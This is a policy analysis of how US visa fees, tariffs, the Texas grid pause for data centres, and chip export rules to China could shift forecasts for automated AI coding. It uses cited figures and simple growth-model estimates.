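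A start-up may have only a few months of cash and may pay its staff largely in shares. The $100,000 fee can determine whether it hires someone from abroad, and its lower cash salaries also give its candidates fewer entries in the visa lottery. This harms competition, and the field may lose some ideas. It has less effect on the forecast date, because that depends on the leading company and because some of the people a start-up cannot afford to sponsor will join a larger firm instead.

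Congress exempted universities from the annual limit on H-1B visas, so they don't enter the lottery, but Trump did not exempt them from the $100,000 payment. A department that wanted to bring a researcher from abroad on an H-1B therefore had to pay it from a research budget.

In August 2026 the government proposed a further charge that would reverse much of this pattern. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every petition that counts towards the annual limit, wherever the worker is. The public could comment until late September, and the department had not issued a final rule by early December.

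| Who is hired | 2025 fee (blocked) | 2026 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign graduate of an American university, by a company | No | Yes |
| New H-1B worker from abroad, by a company | Yes | Yes |
| New H-1B worker from abroad, by a university | Yes | No |
| Existing H-1B worker, on renewal | No | No |

The proposed fee matters more for AI because it would apply to the graduates whom labs recruit from American universities. But a company that hired 250 such graduates in a year would owe about $26 million, which is small compared with what a leading developer spends on chips.

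Other changes could affect whether foreign staff can stay. On the day he extended the fee, Trump also told officials to consider an employer's "recent or planned layoffs" when reviewing its H-1B petitions (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*). The Labor Department has since stopped processing a key step towards green cards (permanent residence) for eight large sponsors, including Microsoft. Its rule raising minimum pay for H-1B workers has also reached the last stage of review (Hindustan Times, *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*). The proposed version would raise the floor for the top wage level from the 67th to the 88th percentile of local pay in the occupation. Leading laboratories probably pay most researchers more than that already.

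Foreign researchers mainly come to American laboratories as students, and the government has tried to restrict student visas too. One rule would have limited many of these visas to four years, after which students would have had to apply for an extension. Doctorates in computer science usually take longer than that, so many students would have had to apply in the middle of their research. Pabian Law (2026) reports that a federal court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was to take effect.

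Science and engineering graduates of American universities can generally work for up to three years on their student visas before they need another status. A graduate who joins a laboratory in 2026 can therefore stay without an H-1B until 2029, through all 36 months of the base case.

### How far American AI research depends on foreign-born staff

Foreign workers held 26.1% of American computer and mathematical jobs in 2019, up from 17.7% in 2000, according to figures Trump cited in the first proclamation. The proportion is much higher in AI research. MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States, so more than three in five had taken them abroad. This measure misses immigrants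 who came to America before university. The sample also includes many academics, and it may represent leading companies poorly because they now publish less.

Evidence about the companies themselves is thinner. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more open immigration, found that 28 of 43 leading American AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. It also found that international students made up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. The first 11 recruits Meta named to its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times. Meta picked them for their reputations, so they may not resemble research staff in general.

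These studies count people already in the country, but the fee applied to people who had not yet come. If three in five researchers are foreign-born but most of them first arrived as students, a charge on hiring from abroad affects only a small part of each year's intake. The proclamation would not have caused the loss of the whole foreign-born workforce, which would be a disaster for American AI.

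### How much a smaller workforce delays automated coding

In the base case, the leading company's research staff grows 1.5x a year. Suppose the fee cut that to 1.3x and kept it there. The log growth rate of staff would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. Researchers have a weight of 0.5, so the growth rate of effective compute would fall by half that difference, from 1.85 to 1.78. The time to an Automated Coder would rise from 36 months to 36 × 1.85/1.78, or about 37.4 months, a delay of about 1.4 months.

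A company that loses 5% of its researchers once, and then grows at 1.5x as before, falls only about five days behind. Its algorithms eventually settle about 2.5% below the level they would otherwise have reached, and effective compute grows by 2.5% in five days at a growth rate of 1.85 a year.

As with compute, the shortfall compounds only if growth stays lower. After three years at 1.3x growth, the company has 35% fewer researchers than it would have had, compared with 5% fewer after the one-time loss.

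| Change in the number of researchers | Delay to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 5% leave once, then growth at 1.5x | 5 days |
| 1.3x for eight and a half months, then 1.5x | 10 days |
| 1.45x a year from now on | 10 days |
| 1.3x a year from now on | 1.4 months |
| No growth from now on | 4.4 months |

A lasting fall in annual growth from 1.5x to 1.3x is a severe assumption. A company with 1,000 researchers would add 300 in a year instead of 500, so the fee would have to stop two in every five hires. But the fee did not apply to students already in the country, and the companies could afford to pay it. If one hire in ten needed a new H-1B from abroad and the company made none of those hires, growth would fall to 1.45x. That is probably still too pessimistic for a leading laboratory, and it gives a delay of ten days even if the restriction lasts.

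The courts reduced the effect further. Even if growth had fallen to 1.3x while the fee was in force, the company would have ended that period about 10% short of researchers and then returned to its old growth rate. That would also delay automated coding by about ten days, or less if the company later hired some of the people it had missed. The fee as enforced so far therefore justifies moving the median forecast for automated coding by no more than ten days.

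The weight given to researchers is uncertain. The estimates for OpenAI give them a weight of 0.67, in which case the fall to 1.3x adds about two months. In the compute-only version, it adds nothing. If AI assistance has already doubled the pace of progress and continues to do so, the delay in the base case shrinks to about three weeks. All these delays are shorter than the six months that result if compute growth slows from 3x to 2.5x a year.

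### A few exceptional researchers

Headcount may be the wrong measure of the fee's effect, because a handful of people may produce most of the important ideas. Losing one of them could matter more than losing a hundred other researchers. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight authors, six of whom were born outside the United States. A policy that reduced the workforce by only 1% would do great harm to AI research if that 1% included people like them.

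Weighting researchers by their contribution lets the base case account for part of this objection. Suppose the best 1% do half of the valuable work. If a fifth of them leave, effective labour falls by 10% and automated coding arrives about ten days later. If all of them leave at once, effective labour halves and the delay is a little over two months.

Even these results may understate the harm, because the formula assumes that enough ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one. If only one team would have found a particular method and everyone else needed another year, losing that team could delay progress by months. But its rivals would still have had access to the compute and data it needed, and competing laboratories have often reached similar methods within months of each other. The possibility of losing such a team therefore widens the range of possible delays more than it raises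 the central estimate.

The fee also probably wouldn't have kept established stars out. Companies compete for them with pay far above $100,000, and many would qualify for an O-1 visa. People whose talent nobody has recognised yet, such as an undergraduate in India deciding where to do a doctorate, are more vulnerable. If visa policy sends that student elsewhere, America may lose an exceptional researcher without anyone noticing. But a student who would have started a doctorate in 2026 would have finished after 2030, and at least one leading forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder is mid-2028. Losing such students therefore matters mainly to people who expect automated coding in the 2030s, and to forecasts of what happens if progress stalls.

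### Where the researchers go instead

A researcher who cannot enter the United States usually keeps doing research elsewhere. In *How do restrictions on high-skilled immigration affect offshoring?* (2023), Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to tighter H-1B limits by employing more people abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada. Companies may be doing this again. Mint reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, is moving to expand in India as visa rules change.

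The leading developer loses little if the researcher joins one of its foreign offices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices there. The researcher may contribute less because of distance from colleagues and limits on access to sensitive work, but they still work for the company. If they instead join an independent laboratory in Britain or Canada, the developer loses them, though some of their ideas will still reach it through publications and later job moves.

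Researchers who move to a Chinese developer have a larger effect on the gap between the two countries. Suppose the leading American company loses 5% of its researchers, and they all join a Chinese rival whose research staff is the same size and growing at a similar rate. The American company falls five days behind its old path and the rival moves about five days ahead of its own, so the gap narrows by about ten days. The world date slips by only five days because it depends on whoever gets there first. If the rival has half as many researchers, the new arrivals increase its staff by 10% and the gap narrows by about two weeks. It would narrow further if they took unpublished methods with them.

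Leading Chinese AI researchers have been slow to leave America. Of 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that 87 were still at American institutions, despite years of worsening relations between the two governments. The count was done too early to show any response to the fee, and these researchers had established careers in America, so younger people may be more willing to leave. Those who do go to China have fewer chips to run experiments on.

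### Restricting immigration to slow AI

Most critics of the fee worry that it will slow American AI. Some people who fear advanced AI have asked whether that is a reason to support such restrictions. They argue that if AI might kill everyone, even a temporary halt to skilled immigration is worth accepting for more time to make AI safe. Governments already control visas, so they would not need a new system for monitoring chips. One proponent added that people who reject even small changes to immigration policy cannot really believe the danger is so great.

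Opponents reply that this last step proves little, because someone can take the danger seriously and still think a policy would fail or have too many drawbacks. They doubt that a campaign on such a divisive subject would succeed, and they expect it to use up political support that other safety measures need. Restrictions would also keep out people who work on AI safety, some of whom have had to leave the San Francisco Bay Area over visa problems. A ban limited to AI workers would be hard to apply because economists and biologists also use machine learning, and an official could reject an economist for using ordinary statistical methods such as regression.

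Another objection is that a shortage of engineers could lead an AI company to spend more on automating their work. The development economist Lant Pritchett argued in *People Over Robots* (2023) that employers who cannot recruit workers from abroad have more reason to build machines that replace them, though he was writing about jobs such as truck driving.

The calculation also weakens the case for the proposal. If a government stopped the leading company's research staff from growing at all, automated coding would arrive 4.4 months later in the base case. Stopping that growth would take far more than a visa fee, since the company could still hire Americans and open offices abroad. A moderate slowdown in compute growth would delay automated coding longer, without keeping anyone out of the country or sending researchers to rival developers.

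Some people who want slower AI progress have suggested redirecting researchers instead of excluding them. America could attach conditions to visas and science grants that draw researchers towards other fields. Countries with smaller AI industries, such as Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore, could also admit more Chinese scientists and engineers. This would slow China without speeding up America, and it could slow America too, because some of those migrants would otherwise have gone there. Whether slowing both countries is desirable depends on whether gaining time matters more than keeping America ahead.

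## Tariffs and the Texas grid pause: the cost and speed of building data centres

A company that wants more compute has to buy chips, most of them made in Asia, and find enough electricity to run them. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs that could have made the chips much more expensive. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, where much of America's new AI capacity is planned, stopped approvals for data centres to connect to the grid. Dean's compute forecast doesn't account for tariffs or a shortage of grid connections.

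### Tariffs and exemptions

Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most imports on 2 April 2025, in Executive Order 14257, the same week AI 2027 came out. Nine days later he signed the White House memorandum *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257*, which confirmed that chips and computers were exempt. The exemption applied retroactively from 5 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Memorandum clarifying exceptions under Executive Order 14257*.

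The law firm Thompson Coburn (2025) listed the exempt product codes. They cover computers and their parts, integrated circuits (including memory), solid-state drives, much networking equipment and chipmaking machines. The list has no codes for transformers, switchgear, generators or cooling equipment, so importers of those goods still owed the duty unless another exception applied.

Trump imposed these tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After a Supreme Court ruling on duties under that law, a US court ordered the government to refund the unlawful tariffs, according to a headline on the page of VATupdate's *Trump Administration Provides Reciprocal Tariff Exceptions for Computers, Smartphones and Other Electronics* (2025). Importers of power equipment may therefore get refunds, but builders who bought the equipment from them may not.

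The tariff on chips themselves has a different legal basis, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. Trump signed it on 14 January 2026 as Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The 25% rate applies only to a narrow set of advanced chips, and products containing them, that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the covered chips.

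The tariff therefore applies to an H200 that enters the United States on its way to a foreign buyer, but not to one bound for a data centre in Ohio. Importers cannot reclaim the duty when they re-export the chip, according to the accountancy firm EY (2026). The tariff thus has more to do with the conditions for selling chips to China than with the cost of building data centres in America.

Trump left open the possibility of further measures and asked his negotiators to report on semiconductor talks by 14 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. A wider chip tariff without the exemption for domestic use would change the forecast far more than the 2025 duties did.

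### Which parts of a data centre bore the duties

Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. The shares in this table are round, illustrative numbers, like the base-case values, and real projects vary.

| Part | Share of cost | Duties of April 2025 | Chip tariff of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers, with memory | 60% | Exempt | Exempt if for use in America |
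| Networking and storage | 15% | Mostly exempt | Largely outside its scope |
| Power and cooling equipment | 15% | Payable on imports | Outside its scope |
| Building and land | 10% | Payable on some imported materials | Outside its scope |

A 20% duty on power and cooling equipment would raise the cost of a data centre by 3% if the builder imported all of that equipment. A 25% duty on the chips and servers would add 15%, and extending it to networking and storage would bring the increase to about 19%. The exemptions therefore spared builders most of the possible cost.

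In the base case, a 10% rise in the price of compute delays a company with a fixed budget by about four weeks. The company can buy only 1/1.1 as much compute, or about 9% less, which is a loss of 0.095 in training compute on the growth model's logarithmic scale. Experiments shrink by the same proportion, which eventually lowers algorithmic efficiency by half as much as training compute, for a total loss of 0.143. Effective compute grows by 1.85 a year on the same scale, so the company needs 0.077 years to make up the difference.

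| Rise in the cost of compute | What could cause it | Delay to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% duty on power and cooling equipment | 9 days |
| 10% | The worked example | 4 weeks |
| 15% | 25% duty on chips and servers | 6 weeks |
| 19% | The same duty on networking and storage too | 7 weeks |

These delays take time to appear in full, because a tariff raises the price of new chips but the company keeps the chips it already has. But if its compute triples each year, two-thirds of the compute it owns a year from now will be new, and after three years nearly all of it will be.

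A tariff that stays at the same rate causes a one-off loss, so the delay does not keep growing. Slowing compute growth from 3x to 2.5x a year delays automated coding by six months. To slow growth that much, tariffs would have to raise the cost of compute by another 20% every year, making it 73% more expensive after three years than it would have been without them.

### Spending plans after the tariffs

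The four-week estimate depends on a fixed budget, but the largest builders' budgets are growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. Even if everything they bought cost 10% more, they could buy about 61% more than in 2025.

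The increase shows that these companies could have absorbed a 10% price rise if they thought the compute was worth it. A company that spends 10% more to buy the same number of chips is not delayed, and its shareholders bear the cost. Without the tariffs, though, the same money would have bought more. The total also includes projects unrelated to AI, and some of the increase may have gone on more expensive parts.

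Smaller developers have less room to do this, but the forecast date depends on the leading company, as with the visa fee. The tariffs in force on AI hardware for American use therefore justify moving that date by nine days at most, and probably less.

### What Texas paused

About a quarter of America's planned AI building is in Texas, according to a CNN figure quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In a letter on 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before approving any more (Abbott, 2026). They were to check whether each project complied with the rules and collect details of its owners, tax breaks, power, water use and effects on its neighbours.

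ERCOT responded the same day by postponing Batch Zero, its first group study of large electricity users, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT had previously studied such projects one at a time. Batch Zero would study those of 75 megawatts or more together to determine how much power the grid can supply to each. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT also stopped giving data centres of that size permission to start drawing power. This affects compute sooner than the postponement does, since it can leave a finished building without electricity.

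Builders could go on building after Governor Abbott's audit order, although the headline of Cobler's (2026) Texas Tribune report, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, suggested a general halt. *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) stressed that the order was not a moratorium on development. ERCOT had always intended to verify developers' information before publishing the results of Batch Zero, and the order moved that check earlier. ERCOT expected the check to take several months but less than nine, and in August it did not ask to move the 9 April 2027 deadline for the results.

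The pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power or to those in the roughly 50 Texan counties outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

In September Abbott made it harder to generate power on site. He told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, including the air permits that gas plants need, until ERCOT finished its audit. This separate pause lasted eight weeks, until 16 November. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) describes a report in which two campaign groups say that, within days of the order, the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired plants meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that the state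 had approved no permits.

### How much of the 474 gigawatts is real

Abbott justified the audit by the size of the queue. Developers had asked for about 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres. The total was more than five times the record peak demand on ERCOT's grid. By comparison, Dean expected all the AI data centres in the world to draw 62 GW in 2027.

Joining the queue cost little compared with building a data centre. To enter Batch Zero, most projects had to post $50,000 per megawatt as security, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, while the chips to fill it would cost tens of billions. Some developers also applied to connect the same project in several places, and a 2025 state law now requires them to disclose duplicate requests within Texas.

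ERCOT itself doubted its projection, based on data from the local utilities, that peak demand would reach 367,790 megawatts in 2032 (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in a statement published by Utility Dive that he believed this was higher than future growth would be. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in its June report that few people in the industry considered the projection credible for planning. The commission told ERCOT to use only the most advanced projects in Batch Zero instead.

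Stricter tests leave much smaller totals:

| Measure | GW | Share of 474 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally accepted into Batch Zero, September 2026 | 194 | 41% |
| Of these, already studied enough to receive their full allocation | 66 | 14% |
| New large users by summer 2030 in ERCOT's adjusted 2025 forecast | 48 | 10% |
| Under construction or permitted, late 2026 | 30 | 6% |
| Drawing power, April 2026 | 6 | 1% |

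The Batch Zero figures come from National Law Review's account of ERCOT's September sorting, which left out 373 projects. The 2030 figure comes from a presentation by Texas RE (2026), which monitors the grid's reliability. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, attributes the count of projects under construction or permitted to the research firm Modo Energy. The April figure comes from ERCOT's monthly report (2026).

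A reasonable estimate is that builders will complete 30 to 66 GW (6% to 14%) of the 474 GW over the next several years. Later batches could add to this, and some projects now under construction could fail. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

Even without the pause, most projects in the queue could not have supplied compute soon. Any project still waiting for its power allocation from Batch Zero would not have received it until April 2027. The pause affects nearly finished sites sooner. ERCOT expected to include six large projects in its August stability assessment, one of the steps before a site can switch on, and up to 17 in the November assessment.

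### Where the pause stands

The grid pause was apparently still in force in early December 2026. National Law Review found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it by 28 November, although press reports about the environmental permits had suggested that Texas had ended its freeze. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission a week later.

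A new pause may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January 2027, promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for Texans. The legislative session runs until May. Zeitlin reports that one investor was reassured by an interview in which she said the moratorium would cover new permits but not projects that already have them, but the industry is waiting to see how strict it will be.

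Other states could do the same. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York began a year-long halt in July 2026. A halt in one state mostly moves building elsewhere, but if several large states imposed halts at the same time, builders would have fewer places to go.

### Why a delay differs from a price rise

A tariff reduces what a given budget can buy. A company can respond by spending more, but no amount of spending will get a particular site running during a pause until an official gives permission. Meanwhile, the chips already bought for the site may sit idle as newer ones come onto the market.

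If every new data centre opened six months late, a company whose compute was due to triple each year would have only 58% of what it had planned for any given date. Automated coding would arrive about five months later in the base case. For a company with a fixed budget, the price of compute would have to rise by 73% to have the same effect.

The Texas pause affects far fewer sites. If a quarter of a company's new capacity is in Texas and all of that quarter always arrives six months late, the company's compute settles about 11% below plan and automated coding arrives about five weeks later. If only one in five of its Texan sites has to wait, automated coding is delayed by about six days.

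Both results assume that the longer wait becomes permanent. If ERCOT lifts the pause and the waiting sites all connect, the company's compute returns to its old path. The company loses some experiments in the meantime, but the effect on a milestone in 2028 or later is close to zero. When a tariff ends, by contrast, the company still lacks the chips it didn't buy because of the tariff, although these soon become a small part of its total.

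Companies can also pay to avoid a delay, by installing gas turbines on site or building in another state. Kern reports that Chevron is building a power plant to supply a Microsoft project without using the grid. At Abilene, the Texas campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, Oracle had received six of eight buildings by 10 September, which Epoch AI estimates at 618 megawatts. Both cases show that large projects can continue during the pause, but neither shows that it was harmless, since Abilene was well advanced before it began.

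Texas may eventually replace the pause with higher costs. The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract that would make data centres pay the full cost of the equipment connecting them to the grid. The state also gives data centres tax breaks worth more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK. If the legislature made them pay the state's 6.25% sales tax on all their computing equipment, a data centre there with the cost shares above would cost about 5% more. A company with a quarter of its new sites in Texas would lose about three days.

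### The scarcest input

A data centre needs chips, memory and power together, so a policy that restricts one of them reduces compute only if that input is the scarcest or becomes so. Suppose a company has chips that need 800 megawatts and grid connections that can supply 1,000. If a regulator withholds 150 megawatts, every chip can still run, and getting those connections back would not help the company unless it could also get more chips. If the regulator instead withholds 300, an eighth of the chips sit idle for lack of power.

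If chip factories are already producing all they can, an American tariff does not reduce the global supply of chips. It may lower the sellers' profits or send some of the chips to buyers in other countries. The four-week estimate assumes that the leading company bears the full price rise and therefore buys fewer chips, so it is probably too high when chips are scarce and that company can outbid everyone else.

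In late 2026 chips were probably scarcer than power nationally. Dean expected AI's worldwide power demand to grow by 47 GW between 2025 and 2027, and Modo Energy counted more than half that amount, 25 GW, in data centres under construction in Texas alone. Brandt Vermillion, who leads Modo's American research, told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, people should worry more about getting enough chips.

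Vermillion did not say whether processors or memory were harder to get. Dean had expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production until about the end of 2027. A buyer would struggle to tell these shortages apart because the memory comes already attached to the processor. This ranking is tentative because it relies on one analyst's judgement and an April 2025 forecast.

Power can still be the scarcest input at a particular site. ERCOT says developers can now build large projects faster than its planners can study and approve the transmission lines to serve them. A company with chips ready for a site that is waiting for transmission loses compute unless it can install the chips elsewhere, even if the country as a whole has spare power.

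The pause as it stood in early December justifies shifting forecasts by about a week at most. If Hinojosa also stopped projects already under construction, which Vermillion said would change the outlook "a ton", power could become the scarcest input for companies that rely on Texas. A five-week delay would then be a better estimate for a company with a quarter of its new capacity there and a six-month wait, and a longer wait would mean a longer delay.

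## Chip export rules and China's share of compute

Export rules help determine how much compute Chinese developers have, so they affect the gap between the United States and China more than they affect when someone first automates coding. Dean forecasts that China's share of the world's AI compute will stay at about 12% until the end of 2027. Since he published that forecast, Washington has changed its rules on China's access to Nvidia chips at least four times, and Beijing has imposed its own restrictions.

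### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025, days after AI 2027 came out, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. Beijing then barred Chinese technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

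On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for a 25% fee. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Business Day reports that Chinese companies wanted the H200 for training, because Chinese chips are better suited to inference (running a finished model).

The new licensing rule followed on 13 January 2026, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. The bureau, known as BIS, had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. Now it would consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips individually, under these main conditions:

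- Exports of a chip model to China may not exceed 50% of the number sold for use in the United States since its launch.
- Exporters must certify that the sales do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. This brings them into the country, where the 25% chip tariff applies.
- Buyers must screen their users and keep out the Chinese military.

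The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argued that officials could hardly check any of these promises once the chips were in China.

### How analysts turned the rule into compute

The 50% cap limits exports to a fraction of a sales total that Nvidia does not publish. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated it in four steps:

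1. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. About 2 million of them were H200s.
2. American customers bought about 85% of the H200s, or 1.7 million.
3. Half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of about 890,000.

The first two steps are rough. CNAS inferred the number of H200s from the date they went on sale, and took the 85% from data on AI supercomputers of all kinds. If Americans bought only 70% of the H200s, the cap for that chip would be 700,000.

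The cap could also rise as Americans buy more of the chips. CNAS expected little change, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. IAPS expected the cap to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, and a year at that rate would bring it to about 1.5 million. CNAS calculated that China could import the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials approved every type of chip the rule allows.

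A total of 890,000 chips looks larger against some baselines than others. It was roughly twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* said exports at the full cap would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. An increase that large implies a baseline of no more than about 360,000 H200s, which looks more like one year's production than all the chips China already has.

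Estimates of China's whole stock are much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a stock of about 2 million. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same raw processing power, so H200 exports at the full cap would add about 45% to that stock.

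### Permission and delivery

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to start shipping H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). It expected the first orders to total about 40,000 to 80,000 chips. On 24 February an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

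Much of the delay came from Beijing. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. In March, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had approved imports, and Nvidia restarted production, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none because the companies held back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States.

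On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) makes clear that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

Deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent began by August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. Each company must keep most of its US-approved allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters' sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in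 Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

A congressional committee revealed in November that the US administration had cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). That is almost exactly the number CNAS had calculated. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to Reuters figures that the trade publication Forkast repeats.

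| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders after the January rule | Over 2 million |
| Estimated American cap | 890,000 |
| American approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total Beijing might admit, as reported in July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies by November 2026 | About 10,000 |

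Adding 890,000 chips to China's total in January would have matched the number approved but greatly overestimated deliveries. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, they got less than 6% of the approved number. Small shipments through intermediaries would add to that total, but nobody has published a count.

The reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, those chips would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and has since stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would pay for about 90,000 H200s, though the total may include other chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia may not yet have recorded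 all of the stockpiled chips as sales, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

If the stockpile is real, Beijing could add those chips to China's compute much faster than Nvidia could make new ones. A compute forecast should count only the chips that have arrived and treat the rest as a possible later addition, with its own probability.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that this remote access provided 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. By that estimate, both are much larger sources of compute than the H200 deliveries so far.

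A new BIS rule has restricted remote access to controlled American chips since 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese-headquartered company remote access to chips whose combined "total processing performance", a measure of speed, exceeds 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

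The rule could have a larger effect than the permission to buy H200s. It could also work faster, because an operator can cut off a customer without moving any chips. The rule affects the H200s that Beijing wants its companies to keep abroad, too. But Mint reports that some small operators may smuggle their chips into China instead. The Commerce Department had eight officers abroad checking on exported chips in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

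### How many chips Huawei can make

China's own output of AI chips depends mainly on Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the country's leading alternative to Nvidia's. CNAS averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 910C chips, assuming that high-bandwidth memory would limit production and that Huawei would get all the memory available to China. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS assumed that a 910D would be about as fast as an H100.

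| Estimate of Chinese output in 2026 | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, as CNAS converts it | About 230,000 |
| Bloomberg, as CNAS converts it | About 550,000 |
| CNAS average, January 2026 | 390,000 |
| IFP range | 227,000–606,000 |

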